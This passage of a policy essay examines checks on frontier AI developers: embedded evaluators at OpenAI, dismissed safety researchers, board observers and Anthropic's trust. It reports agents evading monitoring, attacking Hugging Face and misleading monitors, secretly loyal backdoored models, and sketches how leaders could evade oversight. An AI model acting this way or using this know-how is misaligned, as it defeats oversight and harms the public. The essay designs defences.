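Apollo has the most people on site, and they should learn a good deal in four months. But Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on a study that tested OpenAI's training against scheming, where a model hides its aims from its developers. One of the four questions it is now examining is whether training encourages models to undermine control. Apollo will be judging a research program it has contributed to, and that work may have shaped its sense of what is normal there.

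Goodfire's position is the least independent, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug their models. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A contractor can find serious faults, and Goodfire's refusal suggests it also values working for others, but OpenAI's researchers will have a large say in what it examines.

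### The promise and the agreements

OpenAI says evaluators will have deep access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that it is opening "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about what they learn informally.

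Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what evaluators examine and sets different terms for each evaluator. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they don't provide employee-level access. It also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. It reads this as a retreat, but hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

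Apollo's opinion of the pilot seems to have become less favorable. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step. On December 4, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives few details, but its account is consistent with what Apollo had published about the terms. Without the right to describe the limits on its work, Apollo might have had to wait for its final report to say this, or not say it at all.

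Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, the company's chat program, which is probably the biggest gap for detecting drift. Old messages show how people talked about a practice when it was new. A search for the name of a safety rule might turn up an engineer asking whether it applied to her project, and the answer she got. Nobody can tidy up such messages for an inspection the way hospital staff seem to improve their care when inspectors arrive.

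Letting outsiders read a company's Slack raises reasonable concerns. The messages contain personal matters and unreleased plans, and employees who knew evaluators were reading them might move their conversations to private apps. A company could address most of these concerns by letting evaluators search for agreed terms in messages sent before it signed the agreement with them, after someone outside management has removed personal details.

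### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and confirmed their dismissal on October 1, 2026. Its statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, urging the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators.

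Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

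Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to mean it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and usually keeps employment matters private.

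The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. According to its account, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, partly through disappearing messages on Signal. Greenblatt is an outside researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The inquiry reportedly began after a September news article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The three deny breaking any rules. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also deny being the source of the article.

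A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, but the public evidence does not show whether these three leaked any. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but a worried employee might also use them to talk to someone the company trusted a month earlier.

The other employees cannot settle the question either, but they must still decide what to tell the next evaluator. They know that the person who dealt with METR lost his job soon afterwards. Wang took the message to staff to be that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Some will also remember that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

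A modest fall in each employee's willingness to speak can greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of hearing about a practice. Suppose ten employees know about an odd practice and each has a 20 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has about an 89 percent chance of hearing about it. If dismissals reduce each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to about 40 percent. If only two employees know about the practice, the same change reduces the evaluator's chance from 36 percent to about 10 percent.

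OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases. Before an evaluation starts, it could tell all employees in writing which subjects they may discuss with evaluators and which kinds of information they need approval to share, with a few worked examples. It could also promise that nobody will face discipline for an honest answer within those limits, and let someone outside management decide disputed cases. Employees would still take a risk by speaking, but they would know what they were allowed to say.

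### Models, safeguards and the company's own rules

thezvi makes a more basic criticism of the November agreements, which is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Most earlier work by outsiders has the same limit. It asks what a model can do, whether it might deceive people and whether the safeguards would stop it. METR's assessment of the four developers went further because it gathered information on how each company used and monitored its models, but it did so to find out what AI agents could get away with. Nobody has published an embedded evaluation that asks what the company's staff and leaders get away with.

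Developers chose embedded evaluators for their skill at testing models. Checking conduct requires different skills, such as reading approval records and comparing what people did with what a rule required, which financial auditors do routinely.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September 2026, comes closer to that kind of work. The Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls are checks an organization runs on itself, such as requiring two signatures for a payment. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes the company's commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could read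 this as a duty to find out whether staff follow the controls, while a developer could read it as a duty to have someone test its software safeguards, which is closer to what the November agreements provide. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that takes the narrower reading faces no legal penalty under it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checked OpenAI's conduct against its framework would also be checking whether it obeyed the law. In November the state sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the kind of internal messages that evaluators cannot read, but, like the Challenger commission,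 it comes after something has gone wrong.

An auditor would start by sampling the log. Suppose it shows 1,000 uses of a model without safeguards in a year, and 20 of them lack the required second approval. An evaluator who checks 60 entries at random has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and one who checks 150 has about a 96 percent chance. This would take a few days and require no access to the model, but it would miss uses that were never logged.

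Evaluators could also learn about the company's standards from material they already receive. METR and Apollo will see records from the systems that flag worrying behavior by models. Suppose staff dismissed 15 percent of these flags as harmless early in a long training run and 45 percent late in the run. The systems may have started raising more false alarms, or the staff may have become used to behavior that worried them at first.

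To check whether staff have loosened their standard for dismissing flags, an evaluator could judge afresh 50 flags that staff dismissed early and 50 that they dismissed late, with the dates removed and the order shuffled. If the evaluator would have investigated five of the early flags and six of the late ones, the staff's standard has probably held steady. If the figures are five and twenty, it has probably loosened. Shuffling helps keep any shift in the evaluator's own standard from affecting one group more than the other. Someone else should prepare the set, because some flags will reveal their date by mentioning a model version.

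Incidents would be even more informative. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyze OpenAI's internal incidents, but METR's first assessment concerns a single training run. OpenAI said around the start of October that it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized access connected to its systems. An evaluator could read the records of such incidents in order, as the Challenger commission did with the records of damaged O-rings. The evaluator would ask whether staff had judged each incident against a written rule or against the last one they had accepted. An accident investigator from another industry could do much of this with a little technical help.

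The amount of material is a practical obstacle. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. An agent can search a large archive for a violation described to it. It may be worse at noticing that nobody in a long discussion seemed surprised, because the evaluator would have to think to ask about that. Evaluators who rely on agents should also read a random sample of the records themselves and note anything odd before seeing the agents' findings.

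## Board observers and independent directors

OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators cover models, tests and monitoring records, but not the board meetings where directors decide what the company will do. A board observer may attend those meetings and see the papers, but cannot vote. An independent director can vote, and has no job at the company or other tie that could sway their judgment. Developers have tried both, and OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented.

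### What an observer may do

A board observer usually gets the seat by contract, often as part of an investment. Observers read the same papers as directors, listen to their discussions and can normally ask questions. Unlike directors, they usually owe the company no legal duties of care or loyalty. In 2019 a US federal appeals court ruled that two observers at Tibet Pharmaceuticals were not liable for misleading statements in a share offering, although directors would have been, noting that the two could not vote and that shareholders could not vote them out.

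Observers at board meetings see decisions as directors make them, including the options they reject and the questions nobody asks, which minutes seldom record. An observer who has not absorbed the board's habits can also ask why a board paper treats something as routine, early enough for the answer to change the decision.

Board observers can miss a great deal. Contracts commonly let a company exclude them from discussions to protect legal advice or trade secrets, or when they have a conflict of interest. Directors also talk between meetings, and Delaware law, which governs many American companies, lets them act without meeting if they all consent in writing. Most important, executives write the board papers, so observers may not see what executives leave out. An observer at NASA headquarters in 1985 would have seen the same single chart as the officials there, and it left out temperature.

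If an observer does notice a practice and object to it, only the directors can act on the objection.

### Microsoft's seat

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft executive Dee Templeton took.

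Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer needed. Competition regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, and they had an obvious reason to ask about an observer from a large investor that also sells rival products. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would instead meet regularly with its main partners and investors.

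Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board protected Microsoft from another surprise. It was a poor check on drifting standards because Microsoft earned money when OpenAI released models quickly, and an observer who shares a company's commercial aims may consider the same practices normal.

The events of 2023 also show how much voting directors depend on what executives tell them. Two of the directors who had fired Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board after his return. In May 2024 OpenAI formed a safety oversight committee of three directors and six employees, including Altman, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Four months later OpenAI replaced it with a committee of four outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders had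 to brief the new committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for promises.

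The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to be a director of the Foundation but not of the company (the PBC). The chair has "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings". The chair also receives everything that regularly goes to the company's board, and anything else the board receives that concerns AI safety and security.

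These rights are broad, and the memorandum contains no exception for legal advice or trade secrets. But someone has to decide whether a paper outside the regular set concerns safety. A proposal to give an executive's office its own computing budget could look like a financial matter. Kolter would hear about it if the directors discussed it at a meeting, but he might not if they approved it by written consent. OpenAI's nonprofit board used written consent in 2024 to set out the committee's powers.

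Kolter is unusual among observers because the company must give his committee a contractual right to approve its actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders stand to gain.

What counts as a safety question is less clear. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general include all the committee's actions and decisions among safety questions. The committee may therefore be able to widen its remit by taking up a new matter, but it has to know about the matter first.

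The committee also needs staff who can gather information. The company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, including access to the company's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. California and Delaware secured this access, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

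### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed compliance with each of these promises. It rated the observation rights "presumed compliant" because Kolter still held the post and nobody outside the company could check whether he attended the meetings or received the papers. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many meetings he attended and how often anyone asked him to leave.

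There is better evidence that the committee used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested delays to two models. He said its requests for more information had also held up releases "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee and gave no dates or reasons, but he was testifying in court. The delays caused by requests for information are encouraging for anyone designing an observer's seat, though executives were probably more willing to answer because the committee could have refused approval.

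The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test, and Not For Private Gain describes the decisions that led up to it. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not see why it mattered. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to one evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack began that weekend.

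Staff made these decisions within days of one another, so a committee of part-time directors could not have stepped in unless somebody had alerted them. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which is consistent with drifting standards, but one remark is not enough to establish it.

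Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), a commentary by a longtime critic of the industry, quotes this account from The New York Times. If the warnings stopped with those executives, a board observer could have attended every meeting that spring without hearing of them.

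The committee seems to have had little help in looking for such things itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff overseeing the company, though it had hired people to run its grants. When lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety researchers at the Foundation, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company ensures safety. People who see their job this way are unlikely to use their right to demand staff.

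California's attorney general, who had negotiated these terms, later sued OpenAI. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is also suing the Foundation. A trial might reveal how many of the 80 alleged incidents OpenAI had reported to Kolter's committee.

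### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the time of Not For Private Gain's review, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The overlap does mean that the Foundation's directors know what the company's directors know, but also that most of the people who are supposed to question a decision have already taken part in it.

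Commercial ties can also complicate directors' independence. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join its board and the company's. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

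On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, to its board and the safety committee. He also became a second non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement that two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. On one reading, someone already on both boards should have given up the company seat. OpenAI added Christiano instead, which left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

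On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. A dated statement like this partly serves as the log that newcomers could keep. If his estimate falls sharply by 2028, readers can ask what evidence changed his mind. The statement would be a more useful baseline if it listed practices he would refuse to accept, because a company can loosen a rule without changing anyone's forecast.

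Christiano's background makes him hard to classify as an outsider. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knows how the company worked before its current products existed, and he can ask staff what happened to rules he remembers. He has also spent his career in the same research community as the people he will oversee. He was one of the first trustees of the body that chooses directors at Anthropic.

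### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Outsiders choose some of Anthropic's voting directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove these directors. The number they could elect was to rise over time and as Anthropic raised more money, until they chose a majority of the board. They appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

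Unlike an observer, a director chosen this way can vote against an executive's plan. But the trustees are further from the company than an observer is, and learn about it largely from the people they oversee or appoint. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they can pass their view of what is normal from one member to the next, as the boys in the light experiments did. Technology executives on the board may also share much of the industry's baseline, although neither Kreps nor Hastings came from an AI developer.

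A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic allowed this because the design was experimental and might need fixing, and it set the required majority to rise as the Trust gained power. The provision makes sense for an untested institution, but it lets investors limit the Trust, even though the trustees exist to balance investors' interests.

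### How long directors stay independent

*Zombie Board* (2018), by Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary, compares American companies by the average tenure of their outside directors. Companies' market value and profitability rose with average tenure up to a point and then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and decisions on executives' pay followed the same pattern. Huang and Hilary think directors first learn the business and later become too close to the managers.

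Companies that are doing badly may replace directors more or less often than others, so a comparison alone cannot show that tenure affects performance. Huang and Hilary therefore studied outside directors who died suddenly, because companies do not choose when this happens. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average tenure toward the best level and fall when it moved the average away. However, few directors die suddenly, and share price reactions reflect investors' guesses.

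The result concerns average tenure, which can hide differences that matter for a check on drift. A board of six outside directors who have each served five years has the same average as one with three directors in their first year and three in their ninth, but the second board has both people who remember the original rules and people who have not yet adapted. Share prices are also a poor measure of practices that investors never hear about.

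The UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council writes for listed companies, lists circumstances that are "likely to impair, or could appear to impair" a director's independence. They include serving more than nine years on the board, recent employment by the company, and close family ties with its advisers, directors or senior staff. Appearances matter as well as judgment because shareholders rely on independent directors but cannot know what they are thinking. A board may still call a longer-serving director independent if it explains why. The nine years are counted separately for each director from their first appointment, even if they later take a new role.

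Neither the code nor the research gives a direct answer for an AI developer. The British limit of nine years is longer than Anthropic has existed. Adam D'Angelo, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and was on the safety committee formed in 2024, would pass it in 2027.

Directors may stay fresh for longer than embedded evaluators because they spend less time at the company. A director who attends eight days of meetings a year accumulates 72 days in nine years. An embedded evaluator working full time reaches that total in about three and a half months. If exposure is what wears away an outside view, a term of several years is reasonable for an observer but far too long for an evaluator. But friendship and gratitude for the appointment can also weaken a director's judgment, and these effects may depend more on years than on hours.

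### Designing the seat

Board observers watch executives, so executives should not choose them, and neither should investors who gain from faster releases. The Foundation's board chooses OpenAI's observers, and nearly all of that board's members also govern the company. A developer could ask an outside body, such as a state attorney general or a university, to choose from a list of qualified people. That would bring in a different baseline, but the body might choose for political reasons. If there are two observers, a different body could choose each one.

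A single term of about four years would give each observer time to learn the business, without the incentive to please whoever would decide on a renewal. The two observers should start two years apart. Before receiving any board papers, each would write down what they expect the board to refuse.

**Access to staff and evaluators.** An observer who gives the company 20 days a year does not have time to read logs or interview engineers. One full-time assistant would add about 220 days. The assistant should be free to talk to any employee, without the limits on interviews that Mother Jones criticized in OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. Embedded evaluators should also report directly to the observer, which would fit the evaluators' demand for access to the board. Suppose an executive tells the directors that two people approve every use of a model without safeguards, but the evaluators' sample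 of the log contains uses with only one approval. The observer and the evaluators would see the contradiction only if they shared what they knew.

**Whom the observer may tell.** Most observers must keep what they hear confidential, and a board that expects leaks will hold its discussions elsewhere. The observer's contract could keep ordinary business confidential but allow the observer to report a few named events to a specified outsider: the company excludes the observer from a meeting, withholds a paper, or waives a safety rule without telling the board. The California memorandum provides for the attorney general to meet regularly with the company's senior staff and with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee. It does not require meetings with the chair of the safety committee, who may have the most to report.

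**Protection from removal.** The directors who fired Altman had votes, and two of them were off the board soon after he returned. An observer has no vote and so has less power to keep the seat. The appointing body should be able to remove an observer early only for a stated reason, such as leaking trade secrets, and the observer should be able to send a written response to the same outsider. OpenAI must already give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. The memorandum does not require notice for replacing the committee's chair, and adding that requirement would be a small burden on the company.

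## Whether these checks would expose a covert power grab

NASA's managers had charts of the O-ring damage, and the surgeons at Bristol knew how many babies had died. A newcomer to either group could have learned this. Leaders planning a covert power grab, by contrast, would hide what they were doing because they would expect staff to object. They would also control much of what newcomers, evaluators and board observers could see.

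### How a few people could take control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have usually needed many others to carry out their orders, any of whom could refuse or talk. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead. A small group could also have exclusive access to a system far stronger than any its opponents have. And someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it serves one person while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty of this kind in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Auditors who could only question the model mostly missed it, while a review of the training data found it.

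*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario similar to the executive's exception in the earlier examples. An AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its next model and, without oversight, start using it to gain power for themselves.

Ordinary security measures are weak against senior leaders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that these leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the company's review of their own conduct. The paper adds that junior engineers who train the models also pose a risk, partly because their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

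This reasoning is speculative. Nobody has publicly documented an attempt by an AI developer's leaders to seize power in this way, so there is no way to measure how often a given check would catch one. Most of the evidence on newcomers and reviewers comes from places where people were careless, lenient or used to a practice. The clearest exceptions are the false pollution readings in Gujarat and the accounts at Enron.

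### Four steps in ten months

Suppose the developer with 3,000 staff has an entry log for newcomers, embedded evaluators and a board observer with an assistant. In January the executive's team of eight starts using the most capable internal model without safeguards or logging. In April the chief executive lets this executive waive safety rules alone in urgent cases. In July the team's work becomes need-to-know, visible only to people on an approved list. In October the company signs a new agreement with its evaluators that omits the team's model from those they may examine.

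| Step | Written standard | Who could see it first | Channel | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged use | Published rule requiring two approvals and a log entry | A newcomer who helps run the computers, or an evaluator comparing computing bills with the log | Entry log, or the evaluators' report to the board | One to four months |
| Power to waive rules | Dated earlier version of the rule, naming two approvers | The engineer who receives the first waiver, or the board observer | Anonymous reporting channel, or the observer's outside contact | The same day for the engineer, up to three months for the observer |
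| Need-to-know walls | Rule that every restricted project has an outside reader and an end date | Colleagues who lose access | The observer's assistant | The same day |
| Model missing from the evaluators' list | Complete list of the company's models | The evaluators | Their published statement of what they could not examine | At signing if the list is complete, otherwise perhaps never |

The unlogged use would widen the gap between the computing the company is billed for and the computing it logs. Suppose the team uses 2 percent of the company's computing, and the gap normally varies by about one percentage point from month to month. A single month would look slightly odd. Over four months, the random variation in the average falls to about half a point, so a two-point rise would be hard to miss. But if staff began comparing the bill with the logs in February, the team's use would already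 be part of the gap they considered normal.

A newcomer might also notice the missing records. If the group that runs the computers has 30 people and gains about one a month, four will arrive before the waiver in April. If each has a 10 percent chance of noticing the gap and writing it down, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will. A newcomer who did would probably report it as a software fault, and would often be right. The Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

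The power to waive rules is harder to keep secret, because the staff who operate a safeguard need some reason to switch it off. The engineer who receives the first waiver can compare it with the old rule. OpenAI's staff could also point to the company's agreement with two attorneys general, which its leaders cannot rewrite alone and which requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this requirement the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. An executive might reply that the requirement binds directors and not him. If he already has the override powers that Banerjee and Aarne describe, he might not need a waiver, and then no engineer would receive one.

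Newcomers are poorly placed to notice need-to-know restrictions. An employee who loses access to a team's files knows that something has changed, but someone hired afterward learns only that the company has restricted projects. The company can also give a good reason for the restrictions, since rivals and foreign governments would like to steal its work. The rule should therefore require more than a reason. For each restricted project, someone outside management should choose one reader who may see everything, and the board observer should receive a list of all such projects.

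Evaluators who negotiate the scope of their work can object to a missing model only if they know it exists. Apollo has said it will report the questions it could not assess at OpenAI, but it cannot report the absence of a model it has never heard of. A model that few people use may also seem unremarkable. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* summarizes an Axios report from November 2026 that researchers were debating whether to keep some powerful models for internal use only. There are good safety arguments for keeping models internal, but that practice would make the executive's arrangement look like caution.

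Each observer sees only one step, and each step has an innocent explanation. Suppose that 30 percent of honest developers take any one of these steps in a given year, and that a power grab would involve all four. If an observer starts with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, seeing one step raises it to about one in 300. Seeing all four raises it to about 11 percent if honest companies take the steps independently. They probably don't, because a company worried about theft might restrict a team and shorten the evaluators' list in the same month, so the true figure would be lower. That suspicion would still justify asking questions, but only if one person received all four observations, and the observer's assistant is the natural choice.

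### Ways around the checks

The executive could admit nobody to his team, or only former colleagues who share his view of what is normal. Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that AI companies were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. His warning reached the public, but Anthropic lost an employee who was willing to raise such concerns. A developer could let the board observer's assistant choose some of the recruits to restricted teams and interview everyone who leaves those teams.

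Leaders could also avoid exposure by controlling who the evaluators are and which employees they interview. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' research teams as well as the staff they meet. During the summer pilot, the two outside researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they could also let leaders who were hiding something see which files the evaluators had opened. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing." In the scenario, an employee could tell the evaluators about the missing model in one sentence.

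Leaders could also negotiate a narrow scope without refusing anything outright. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the three dismissed OpenAI researchers think the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that he believed Sam Altman had already promised. The three have a dispute with the company, and nothing shows that OpenAI is using the terms to conceal a plan. But a leader hiding a plan could make the same requests as one worried about trade secrets, and the evaluators could not tell them apart.

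Dismissing one or two people may be enough to silence many. Balesni wrote, in a post quoted by CNBC, that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. One remedy is to require everyone on a restricted team to meet an evaluator alone for fifteen minutes each quarter, so that a meeting would not reveal who had raised a concern. But a leader could still work out the source if only two people knew the secret.

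Most of the scheduled checks would come too late if the executive acted quickly. If a developer replaces one of its six evaluators every three months, about three new ones arrive during the scenario's ten months. If the executive instead completes all four steps in six weeks, there is a 46 percent chance that a new evaluator arrives in that time, and the same chance that a quarterly board meeting takes place. Newcomers who fill in a form after 30 days would mostly do so too late. Banerjee and Aarne consider the threat from executives especially serious if AI's abilities advance faster than the rules for controlling them.

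A control that prevents misuse is more useful against a fast plan than a review that discovers misuse afterward. For example, software can block anyone from running the model without safeguards until two people in different reporting lines have entered their keys, and this works from the first day. An executive planning a power grab would then have to involve someone else, either to enter the second key or to get around the software. A patient leader could instead wait for an evaluator who keeps asking about an exception to the rules to finish her term, so her list of open questions should go to her successor and the board.

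### When AI agents do the work

New staff often do the work that would expose a covert plan, such as matching bills to records, handling requests for access and preparing data. If AI agents take over these tasks, a developer may have fewer newcomers, and they may see less. In the earlier example of a 500-person company, cutting monthly hiring from 3 percent of staff to 1 percent would reduce the number who still see the company as outsiders do from 41 to about 15.

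A covert plan is also more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose a plan needs 40 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them talks is 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to 23 percent, and it would be lower still if the leader chose the five for their loyalty.

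Adding copies of a model does not add independent judgments as adding people does, because the copies have all had the same training. If one accepts an unlogged request, the rest probably will too. A developer could train its models to refuse to help with a power grab and to report the request. But the leaders who might make that request also have authority over the training, and one of them could have the refusal removed or a hidden loyalty added. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it gives evaluators some source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Evaluators looking for a hidden loyalty would need to choose the data themselves, because a leader could leave out the relevant part.

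AI agents could also make a power grab easier to detect. They usually leave written records of what they do, whereas executives can talk without leaving any. Many agents also start each task with no memory of the last one, so they are less likely than people to get used to a practice. An evaluator could give an agent the original rule and each month's exceptions, and ask it to judge them afresh. The agent's standard would still depend on its training, so the evaluator should use a model from a different company and read a sample of the cases herself.

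Neither advantage is dependable. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Axios's sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Records also help only if somebody reads them. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face before anyone noticed, even though nobody at the company was trying to hide it.

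### What a clean report is worth

The best argument for the checks is that they increase the number of people a leader has to deceive. The leader's team would need consistent stories for the group that runs the computers, the evaluators and the board observer. A false log would also have to match the computing bill, the access records and the memories of people who left. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter, which would stop the team from correcting its story later. Even a modest risk of discovery might deter a leader who would lose everything if the plan failed.

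There is some evidence that staff will talk despite the risk to their jobs. Axios had more than two dozen sources for its November report, which appeared weeks after OpenAI confirmed the three dismissals. But those sources were describing worries that many colleagues shared, and it is unclear whether any member of a loyal team of eight would talk.

Refusals can also be informative if outsiders learn of them, as they can under Apollo's terms but could not in the summer pilot. A refusal is a strong signal only if refusals are rare. If a company declines 30 requests a year to protect trade secrets, a refusal meant to hide a power grab will not stand out.

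The best argument against the checks is that the people they are meant to catch can shape nearly all of them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the new oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. Anthropic will pay its first evaluator directly, although it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

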